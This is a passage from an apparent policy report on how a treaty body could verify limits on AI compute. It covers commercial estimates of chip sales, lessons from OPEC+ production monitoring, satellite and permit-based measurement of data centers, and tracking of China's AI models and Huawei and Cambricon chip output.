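Suppose a chipmaker has booked packaging for 10,000 wafers in a quarter, each wafer holds 16 chips, and 95% of the chips work. The company could make 152,000 chips. But if each chip needs eight stacks of memory and suppliers have only 1.1 million stacks, the limit is 137,500. If analysts can trace only 120,000 chips to buyers, as many as 17,500 are unaccounted for. The company may have produced less than it could, kept some chips in stock, or sold some to an unknown buyer. The last possibility is the one that would interest a treaty body.

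Companies seldom publish such orders, so analysts have to ask people who know about them. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* attributes its optimism about Google's TPUs to "supply chain channel checks", which means asking suppliers and distributors. According to Mora's *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia*, Omdia based its estimates on companies' capital spending, server shipments, and information from vendors and distributors.

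For data centers, SemiAnalysis relies more on public evidence, such as permits, property records, satellite images and documents from freedom-of-information requests. Another firm could check this evidence itself, unlike private conversations with suppliers.

The firms generally do not disclose their full calculations. When Epoch AI estimated sales by the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon, it treated outside analysts' figures as single numbers rather than ranges because the analysts do not publish the models behind them.

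### Who bought Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024?

In December 2024, Omdia estimated how many Hopper chips the largest buyers had bought that year. Bloomberg's analysts estimated how much of Nvidia's revenue came from four of those buyers. Epoch AI collected both sets of figures, which are easiest to compare as each company's share of the four companies' combined purchases.

| Buyer | Hopper chips (Omdia) | Share of the four companies' chips (Omdia) | Share of the four companies' spending (Bloomberg) |
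|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 45% | 46% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 21% | 22% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 18% | 18% |
| Google | 169,000 | 16% | 14% |

The shares are close, but that does not show that the totals are accurate. If both firms had missed a quarter of every company's purchases, the percentages would be the same.

Nvidia later published a figure that can be used to check Omdia's estimates. A slide from its March 2025 conference, Nvidia (2025), puts the four largest US cloud providers' purchases of Hopper GPUs at 1.3 million in 2024. Forrester's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025) names the four as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Omdia's total for these companies, including 125,000 for Oracle, was 975,000, which is 25% less than Nvidia's.

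Confusion over which companies Nvidia counted cannot explain the whole difference. Nvidia's chief executive said the matching figure for Blackwell orders left out Meta, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (2025). Even if the Hopper figure included Meta, it would still exceed Omdia's total of 1.2 million for all five companies. Omdia may have missed some indirect purchases, and it published its estimate before the year was over.

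Bloomberg's figures also seem to lead to an underestimate. Bloomberg attributes 32% of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, or about 36% of its data center revenue. Applying that share to the roughly 2.7 million Hopper chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2024 gives about 985,000 chips, and adding Omdia's figure for Oracle brings the total to 1.1 million. The conversion is rough because large buyers pay less per chip, but if a treaty body had used a range of 975,000 to 1.1 million, Nvidia's figure would have been above it.

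The body could have made a closer estimate for free. Nvidia had told investors that large cloud providers accounted for 45% to 50% of its data center revenue, which by the same calculation gives 1.2 to 1.35 million chips. But the 1.3 million figure also comes from Nvidia, so these statements don't independently confirm it.

*Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) reports that Nvidia declined to comment on Omdia's estimates and that a Microsoft spokesperson spoke only in general terms about working with chipmakers. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, about 50% more than Omdia estimated it bought, but never confirmed whether it did.

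An underestimate like Omdia's could help a government hide chips, though it would not lead a treaty body to accuse an honest one. If a government had declared 975,000 chips and hidden the other 325,000, Omdia's estimate would have matched the declaration.

### Larger disagreements

The firms differ much more over Amazon's own AI chips. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of them in 2024. Epoch AI estimates about 500,000 from SemiAnalysis's production figures, with 300,000 Trainium2 chips and 200,000 older ones. Epoch AI does not know how Omdia divided its total between old and new chips, so it cannot tell which chips account for the difference.

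Analysts also disagree about prices, which affects any chip count calculated by dividing revenue by price. HSBC put the price of a GB200 rack with 72 Nvidia chips at $2.6 million, while SemiAnalysis put it at $3.2 million to $3.5 million. A country that spent $10 billion on these racks would have about 277,000 chips at HSBC's price and about 206,000 to 225,000 at SemiAnalysis's.

Sightline Climate estimated that only about 5 of the roughly 12 gigawatts of data center capacity due to open in the United States in 2026 were under construction. In June 2026, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis disputed this in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026), writing that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. They think Sightline tracks mainly large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely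 to be delayed. Their argument is plausible, but the site-by-site data behind it is in a product that SemiAnalysis sells.

Some disagreements are only about definitions. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) points out that Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle site to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis counts linked campuses as one supercomputer, which puts Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus at the top. An agreement that required governments to declare large data centers would have to specify whether linked campuses count as one site.

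### Obstacles to citing them

A treaty body would have trouble defending an accusation against a state if it relied on a paid estimate. It could not publish the calculation without the firm's permission, and without an uncertainty interval it could not say how likely the accusation was to be wrong. If it followed the climate convention's rule on data that reviewers cannot share, it could not base a finding on most of these products.

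SemiAnalysis asks buyers to discuss licensing and price with its sales team, so a treaty body might be able to negotiate a right to publish. Standard terms can be much stricter. For example, a 2024 version of the *Terms of Use* of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company that measures models rather than chips, limits visitors to personal, noncommercial use and generally forbids them to copy or republish any part of the site.

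Outsiders also cannot check how often the firms have been wrong. SemiAnalysis sends update notes to its subscribers, but checking its accuracy would take a public record that lists every past estimate next to the eventual outcome. Knuhtsen and colleagues offer some evidence of accuracy. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast of the capacity that large cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 moved by only about 1%, though a stable forecast can still be wrong.

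They also list successful predictions, including delays at sites that the developer Core Scientific was building for the cloud company CoreWeave. They count as another success a forecast that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026. The forecast matched the company's own guidance, but in June nobody could yet know whether CoreWeave would reach that figure. A treaty body would also need to see the predictions that failed.

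### The case for using them

Analysts sometimes get much closer to the truth than the free trackers. Epoch AI's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 2.5 million, but Amazon later announced 1.4 million. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley had used packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million of these chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies about 275,000 chips in 2024. The two years together come to about 1.4 million, almost exactly Amazon's number.

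The match is partly luck, because Morgan Stanley's number was an early forecast and chips leave packaging well before they reach a data center. Still, the packaging figures would have been a good reason to doubt 2.5 million.

Analysts can also be much faster. The press reported Omdia's estimates of 2024 chip purchases before the year ended, while Epoch AI did not launch its ownership dataset until April 2026. If a government were secretly accumulating chips, an estimate that arrived more than a year late could be useless.

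The firms also have a commercial reason to be accurate, because an investor who loses money on a bad forecast can cancel the subscription. A cloud company knows how many chips it bought, so it can spot a mistake about itself, though it has little reason to tell anyone. Some clients are also companies whose chips the analysts count, and a treaty body would have to consider this conflict of interest.

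Industry contacts may not stay candid if their answers could get a government into trouble. A supplier that talks freely to an analyst who writes for investors may refuse to talk, or may mislead the analyst, if it knows a treaty body is using the results. Oil producers have had a similar incentive to withhold or distort information for decades.

### What OPEC has tried

OPEC+, a group made up of the oil-exporting countries in OPEC and their allies, already relies on commercial estimates to judge whether its members are keeping to agreed limits on oil production. Members have reasons to misreport their output, as Mollet and Al Muhanna explain in *OPEC Oil Production Data* (2018). They can exaggerate it to claim a larger quota or understate it to hide overproduction. According to S&P Global, whose own estimates are included, OPEC+ therefore averages the estimates of several outside organizations,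 mostly commercial firms, and uses the result to assess compliance.

These estimates are far from perfect. Mollet and Al Muhanna, of a Saudi research center, found that nobody could verify the data and that estimates of OPEC's total output could differ by 1.5 million barrels a day, or 4% to 5%. Many of the organizations consulted one another before publishing, which the two researchers called "something of an echo chamber".

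Averaging estimates helps much less when the estimators get their information from the same source. If three firms each tend to be wrong by 20% for unrelated reasons, their average will typically be wrong by about 12%, but it will still be wrong by 20% if all three rely on the same supplier for their information. A treaty body that combined several firms' chip estimates would need to know where each firm got its information, which is what the firms are least willing to reveal.

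The choice of firms can also become political. OPEC+ stopped using figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) in March 2022, as relations between them deteriorated. A source told Argus Media that the group had lost trust in the agency's numbers. In February 2025, OPEC+ replaced the US Energy Information Administration and the consultancy Rystad with three firms, MEES reported. President Trump had recently called on OPEC to raise output, though OPEC attributed the change to "thorough analysis" by its staff, according to BOE Report.

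Such changes can affect whether a country is found to comply. FactSet notes that how much OPEC+ countries overproduce depends on the data source. Suppose an AI agreement capped a country at 1 million H100-equivalents and three firms estimated its total at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4 million. The average is 1.1 million, which is over the cap. Without the highest estimate, the average falls to 0.95 million and the country is in compliance. The parties should therefore agree on how to choose and replace the firms before anyone knows which countries their estimates would help.

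OPEC+ has also commissioned a study of its own. In November 2025, its ministers approved yearly assessments of how much oil each member can produce, as a basis for future quotas, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). The group planned to hire the US consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton to assess 19 of its 22 members. Business Recorder's *OPEC+ members to undergo annual oil capacity audit under new plan* cites sources who said that Russia, Iran and Venezuela, which were under US sanctions, objected to an American firm. China might well object to an American firm counting its AI chips for the same reason.

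Iraq rejected the study's results a year later. The study put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, according to *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026), or 5 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*, which gives Iraq's own figure as 5.2 million. OPEC's secretary-general had called the process "independent and objective", but OPEC+ put off using the findings, possibly until June 2027. Iraq's figure was 4% to 6% higher than the study's, a much smaller gap than the 25% between Omdia's and Nvidia's Hopper figures.

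### What an AI treaty body could do

The simplest option is for the treaty body to subscribe under a confidentiality agreement and use the estimates to decide where to look. Petro-Logistics advertises the OPEC Secretariat as a subscriber to its *OPEC+ Production Monitor*, so OPEC may do this alongside its averages. If an analyst's workbook showed 300,000 more chips going to a country than its government had declared, inspectors could ask for purchase records and visit the sites. They could then cite the records in their finding instead of the workbook, so the workbook's secrecy would matter much less. This would work only if the agreement let inspectors demand records without first proving their suspicion.

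Commissioning an audited series would cost more, but the treaty body could write its requirements for definitions, intervals, fixed versions and reproducibility into the contract. An auditor would need to see the firm's notes and sources, even if the sources' names stayed secret.

Iraq's objection suggests that the agreement itself, and not only the contract, must say what happens when a state rejects an estimate. Otherwise a state could escape an unwelcome estimate by refusing to accept it. For example, the agreement could let the estimate stand until an independent panel has reviewed it, and give the panel a fixed number of days to do so.

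## How are AI data centers found and measured from satellite images and permits?

Estimates of chip sales, free or paid, mostly start from what companies say about themselves, but a large data center also leaves evidence that its owner can't easily hide. Its cooling equipment is usually visible in satellite images, and in the United States its builder normally has to file permits that the public can read. Epoch AI uses the images and permits to estimate how much power a site can draw and how much computing it can do.

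### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a news report, a company announcement, a social media post or another database, and then looks for the exact location. It rarely finds one by scanning the map. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was already in its GPU Clusters database. For one Amazon site, the researchers knew only the county, which was Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of it, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the building design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

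Analysts can distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. A building of similar size surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show when land is cleared and when roofs go on, but each pixel is ten meters wide. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which Epoch AI buys. According to FAS, a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, monthly images of 100 sites would cost $1.2 million a year.

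Permits provide details that satellite images don't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, though some of the largest sites have much less backup. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned.

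Other paperwork can help too. At one site, Epoch AI found a notice for a transmission line that would supply another 100 megawatts, and assumed that all of it was for the fifth building. Dividing by 1.2 to allow for cooling and other overheads gives 83 megawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI added to its projection.

### From cooling towers to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing a building can do. Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

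IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the multiplier for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI sets it at 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better information.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, the model calculates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute make one cooling tower ton, which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

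144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but both measure the heat the towers can remove, not the power the chips use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building at 79 megawatts of IT power, so seven towers could remove about 2.7 times as much heat as the computing equipment produces. Google may have installed spare towers, and a tower's real capacity depends on how the operator runs it. A treaty body that treated cooling capacity as IT power would have badly overestimated how much power this building's computing equipment uses.

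The model's estimate can be even further off if someone misidentifies the equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. A smaller error, such as 50%, might have gone into the dataset unnoticed.

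The model doesn't cover standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) buildings, because they have no obvious external cooling fans. One such building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space, but a government that wanted to hide a data center could copy the design and accept some inefficiency.

### From megawatts to chips

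Sometimes a company has disclosed how many chips a site has and of which type. Epoch AI then calculates the power from the chips, which it considers more reliable than using the cooling equipment:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. In most cases the chips are unknown and Epoch AI has to work in the other direction:

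number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of the chip alone × server overhead × IT overhead)

For servers without a suitable data sheet, Epoch AI uses its usual factor of 1.74 for the two overheads combined. It then converts the chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, as in its sales data. *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's automatic log of changes to the dataset, shows the result for an Anthropic site called Lake Mariner. The site's 42 megawatts of IT power correspond to 25,100 Google TPUv7 chips, at about 1,670 watts per TPU including its share of the other equipment. Those chips equal 59,000 H100-equivalents.

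To do this, Epoch AI has to guess the type of chip. It checks its ownership dataset for the chips the owner was buying at the time, again allowing a quarter for installation. Its figures for Omaha show how much depends on this guess.

| Building at Google Omaha | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
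| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Omaha's fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first at the same power, because newer chips perform more operations per watt. Google's site in nearby Papillion has the same 237 megawatts as Omaha's first three buildings, but Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* estimates that it has about half their computing capacity because it assumes the chips are older. If Google replaced those chips with new ones, satellite images might not show the change.

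A change in the assumed chips can also greatly change an estimate of a site's computing capacity. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its figure for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimate of the site's power fell by only 1%. A limit in megawatts would therefore be easier to check from outside than one in H100-equivalents, but it would allow more computing each year as chips improved.

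### Six estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI knows more about Abilene than about most sites. It has six sources for the site's power, including direct reports and results from its own cooling and chip models. These give a total facility power of 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy and consistent figure. For all eight buildings, the range would be 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts.

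Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 103 megawatts of IT power per building, so facility power is about 1.43 times IT power. Crusoe, which built the site, had disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Epoch AI counts these as about 127,000 H100-equivalents per building, or just over a million for the site.

In September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that six buildings totaling 618 megawatts were now with the customer. That is 103 megawatts per building, the same figure Crusoe had already reported, so Oracle's statement mainly shows that two business partners agree. It is a weak test of what outsiders can learn from satellite images.

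Epoch AI has had more trouble telling when the buildings started operating, because a building can look finished from outside for months before all its chips are running. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that four buildings were operating, with 0.6 gigawatts of facility power. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational, which is the IT power of only two buildings. Epoch AI then halved its estimate. The other two buildings had looked complete from outside since March.

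The listing for the last two buildings, which account for a quarter of the site's listed capacity, is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that they began operating on November 1, though its latest high-resolution image dates from July. It reasoned that Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 had opened seven months later, in April. But the same record now lists May 23 as Building 3's opening date, which would move the date for Building 8 to late November.

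Satellite images sometimes show that a building is operating. At Papillion, Epoch AI saw water vapor rising from the cooling towers of two buildings and concluded that both were operating. At another site, it saw vapor from five of the seven cooling towers at each of two buildings and inferred that both were running close to full capacity.

### How accurate the estimates are

In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained a site's true cooling capacity, the cooling model was almost exactly right. In other cases, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of some other reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips.

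The model may be less accurate on a new site than in these comparisons. Epoch AI acknowledges that the largest error was higher before it tuned the model, partly on the reference values, and a model usually fits the data used to tune it. Some of the reference values are also estimates, and product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts.

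Epoch AI claims that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 500 megawatts, the range is about 360 to 700 megawatts. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of estimates would fall within a factor of about 1.5. A treaty body would then need an estimate of at least 770 megawatts to be 95% sure that a site exceeded a 500-megawatt limit.

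Epoch AI's estimates of data center power are uncertain by a factor of 1.4, which makes them much more certain than its estimates of training compute. Even the most certain class of training compute estimates has a 90% interval of a factor of 3 in each direction. Estimates of a data center's H100-equivalents are less certain than those of its power whenever Epoch AI has to guess which chips it uses.

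Forecasts are even less reliable. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to reach one gigawatt of facility power during 2026. Abilene was expected to reach that level in July but passed it only in November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio was due to reach it in May, and Microsoft's site near Atlanta in March. By late November, they had 676 and 636 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI. Even with the higher overhead ratio of 1.4, neither site's facility power would have reached one gigawatt.

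Prometheus had fallen behind partly because the original estimate included the wrong buildings. In April 2026, an industry expert told Epoch AI that one building was not for AI and that several others did not contain the chips Epoch AI had assigned to them, errors that images of the roofs would not have revealed. Epoch AI then lowered its estimate of the site's final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

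### How much of the world the list covers

When Epoch AI launched the list in November 2025, its 13 American sites had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, the list had 86 sites, and Epoch AI estimated their share at 44%. By December 3, the share had risen to 46%.

The first percentage compares the listed sites with all chips delivered to customers, while the latest compares them with chips in operation, a smaller total. Some of the increase may therefore come from the change in definition. The 90% interval around the latest estimate is also wide, from 30% to 79%. The sites missing from the list would have about a quarter as much computing capacity as the listed sites at the top of that range, and more than twice as much at the bottom.

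Epoch AI deliberately leaves out many sites. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives the usual minimum as about 100 megawatts of IT power at full size, with a lower minimum outside the United States. Epoch AI also excludes most sites that opened before 2024. Most of the listed sites are American, but some are in other countries, such as Huawei's at Horinger in China.

Many large data centers are below that minimum. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, compiled records of 403 American data centers run by or for large cloud companies and checked them against satellite images. The data centers' average capacity was 39.9 megawatts, including cooling. The comparison is imperfect, because Epoch AI counts a whole campus as one site and many of the 403 may contain few AI chips.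 But an owner could spread many AI chips over dozens of buildings like these.

Smaller sites are also harder to tell from other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify an AI agreement, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. It cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, which is probably an undercount. Investigators would have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States has at least 137, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws only about as much power as a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

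Software could help with the search. Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) tested in *Infra-Bench CLS* whether AI models could recognize ten kinds of infrastructure in free satellite images with ten-meter pixels. Each image covered 600 by 600 meters centered on a known facility, and its label came from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain. The best model had an F1 score of 77.6% on data centers. F1 combines the share of data centers the model found with the share of its data center identifications that were right. The same model scored below 40% on two types of substation, which look nearly identical at that resolution.

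The result is encouraging for sorting known facilities, but searching a country is much harder. Every test image contained one of a few kinds of infrastructure, while most of the Earth's surface contains none. A country of 9 million square kilometers has 25 million squares the size of those images. If a model wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to check 25,000 false alarms. The labels also cover data centers in general, so the model did not learn to distinguish those with AI chips.

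FAS doubts that satellite images can reveal unknown data centers, even large ones, because the buildings can look too generic. It considers the images more useful for tracking construction at a known site.

### Comparing images with claims and permits

The FAS study followed a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, from May 2024 to November 2025. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the day before supports this. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a treaty body could have used the images to ask the company about the discrepancy.

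FAS also describes a case in which pictures revealed an apparent breach of a legal limit. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The same approach could enforce a treaty limit on anything that stands outdoors, but not on AI chips, which are housed inside buildings.

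The FAS author also worked on Epoch AI's list, so the study does not independently test the method. The method looks less precise in the study's check of the first Colossus site, where Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts and the published capacity was 300 megawatts.

Gas turbines also produce pollution that satellites can measure. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2. They averaged readings from a NASA instrument over two-week periods and subtracted the area's usual pollution. They then corrected the results using seven power plants with chimney monitors, where the satellite estimates had been too low by a factor of 1.78.

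The researchers first detected the plant in December 2025. After February 2026, it emitted an average of 870 ± 165 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. That is about 19 times what they expected from a permit for 41 permanent turbines, because the company was still relying on temporary units, most without the required pollution controls. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggests that some turbines were not yet running.

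This method can show that a power plant is active, which ordinary photographs seldom do. But if the plant had emitted only the expected amount, the satellite analysis would not have detected it. A data center that draws power from the grid may have no plume of its own, so a treaty body could not treat the lack of a plume as evidence that a site was idle.

### What images cannot show

Images of a finished data center don't show the chips inside or what they are doing. Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, so capacity also overstates average use. A site running at 70% of capacity might be training one large model, answering customers' questions or both, and several companies may share the building.

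Trackers often have to guess who uses a data center. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user of the Omaha and Papillion sites, because cloud companies often keep their arrangements with AI developers secret. Sometimes the owner is uncertain too. In an October 2026 update, Epoch AI named Meta as the speculative owner of the chips at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and cut the site's projected computing capacity from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

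Thermal images might at least help show whether a building is in use. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can measure heat at 3.5 meters per pixel, and FAS suggests testing it on data centers.

Before the roof goes on, satellite images of a data center's foundations may also show how many rows of server racks the owner plans to install, according to FAS. A treaty body could search commercial archives for such images, even of buildings finished before the agreement began, but would find them only if a satellite had photographed the site at the right time.

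## How much of China's AI development do the trackers see?

An agreement to limit AI would have to bind both China and the United States, but many of the trackers' methods depend on material that is easier to get in the United States, such as investor calls and building permits. Trackers have fairly good records of the models Chinese developers release. Their estimates of China's chips are much rougher, and they have studied few of its data centers in detail.

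### Models

By September 2025, Epoch AI's database had about 169 Chinese models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, about a quarter of the world total, and about 320 American ones, over half the total. The published counts are smoothed, so they may differ slightly from the actual counts. At the start of 2023, the counts were 4 for China and 17 for the United States. China reached half the American count within a year and has stayed near half since.

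Epoch AI can include a model in this category only if it can tell that training took more than 10^23 FLOP. More than 60% of the entries in its database have no compute figure, so the count could omit a large Chinese model if little is known about it.

The ratio also depends on which models a tracker selects. *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024* (Bett, 2025) lists 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones, a ratio of nearly three to one instead of two to one. Epoch AI's criteria for notability include more than 1,000 academic citations or a million monthly users. Such criteria would not be useful to a treaty body, because a model can exceed a compute limit whether or not it is well known.

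Epoch AI looks for new models with a weekly automated Google search, and its staff add others by hand. Epoch AI says its team has more trouble finding models through Chinese-language documents and websites, but believes this matters little for the largest models. That is plausible for models their developers want people to use, but a search can't find a model that nobody has announced. Epoch AI is also less confident of its coverage of smaller Chinese models, and the MIRI draft would start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, far below the largest models.

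Epoch AI often has more information about the Chinese models it finds than about American ones. Most Chinese labs publish their models' code and weights (the trained parameters), according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). Anyone can count the parameters in published weights. If the developer also states the number of training tokens, an outsider can calculate the training compute with the usual formula. By contrast, Epoch AI had to guess the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 from the likely scale of similar models.

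Published weights don't show which chips the developer used or for how long. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* checked the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found that hardware varied widely and was seldom disclosed. Chinese developers may have a particular reason not to disclose their chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips, and a company that used smuggled chips is unlikely to describe them in a paper.

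Financial figures can help estimate compute when technical figures are missing. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute, 22.6% of it on final training runs, and that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, MiniMax's entire $141 million would have bought about 10^26 FLOP, and the share for final runs about 2.3×10^25. A treaty body could therefore be fairly confident that MiniMax had not exceeded a limit of 10^26 FLOP with that money, even if it knew nothing about the company's models.

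### Chips made in China

Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, does not say how many of its Ascend chips it sells. Epoch AI therefore combines estimates from the analysts SemiAnalysis and Bernstein, the news outlets 36kr, Bloomberg and the Financial Times, and the US Commerce Department. The two main Ascend chips were the 910B and the newer 910C.

| Estimate by | 910B, 2024 | 910C, 2024 | 910B, 2025 | 910C, 2025 |
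|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | 50,000 | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 | No figure | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| 36kr | 400,000 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Financial Times | 200,000 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Bloomberg | No figure | No figure | No figure | 300,000 |
| Epoch AI (combined) | 400,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |

The Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 Ascend chips of all types for 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Many Ascend chips had foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of a 910C found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. If the department left such chips out, both figures could be right.

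SemiAnalysis and Bernstein disagree mainly about how quickly Huawei switched to the 910C, which is more than twice as fast as the 910B. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, SemiAnalysis's chip count for 2025 comes to about 560,000 H100-equivalents and Bernstein's to about 390,000. Epoch AI's estimate is 530,000, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000. Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis more because it published much more detail. But Bernstein's total is below the interval, and a treaty body would want an interval wide enough to include it.

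Epoch AI's figures for Huawei have also changed a good deal. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, used a reported figure of 200,000 for 910B production in 2024, half the number now in the sales data.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s and less than 4% of Nvidia's output. It based the estimate on the supply of memory, which limits how many chips Huawei can finish. The total consists of 430,000 older chips using stockpiled and smuggled memory, 240,000 using Chinese high-bandwidth memory, 80,000 more using smuggled memory, and 750,000 of a model that needs only a cheaper type of memory. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship the same total. This match only partly supports the memory calculation, because the 750,000 figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

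Other writers think Huawei is even further behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. If Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 production is right, Nvidia would have to sell more than 106 million H100-equivalents in 2027 for this to be true, over four times what Epoch AI expects for 2026. The article argues for keeping US export controls. Much of the research on China's chips comes from people who have taken a side on those controls, and a treaty body should take that into account.

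Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, is much easier to count because it is a listed company and its annual report gives unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Most were Siyuan 590s, its AI chip for data centers, but the total includes small, cheap chips for other devices. To remove these, Epoch AI estimated that Cambricon had sold 13,901 of the small chips in 2024 for 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan each. Revenue from small chips in 2025 was 3.39 million yuan, so at the same price:

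3,393,000 yuan ÷ 471 yuan = about 7,200 small chips

117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232 Siyuan 590s

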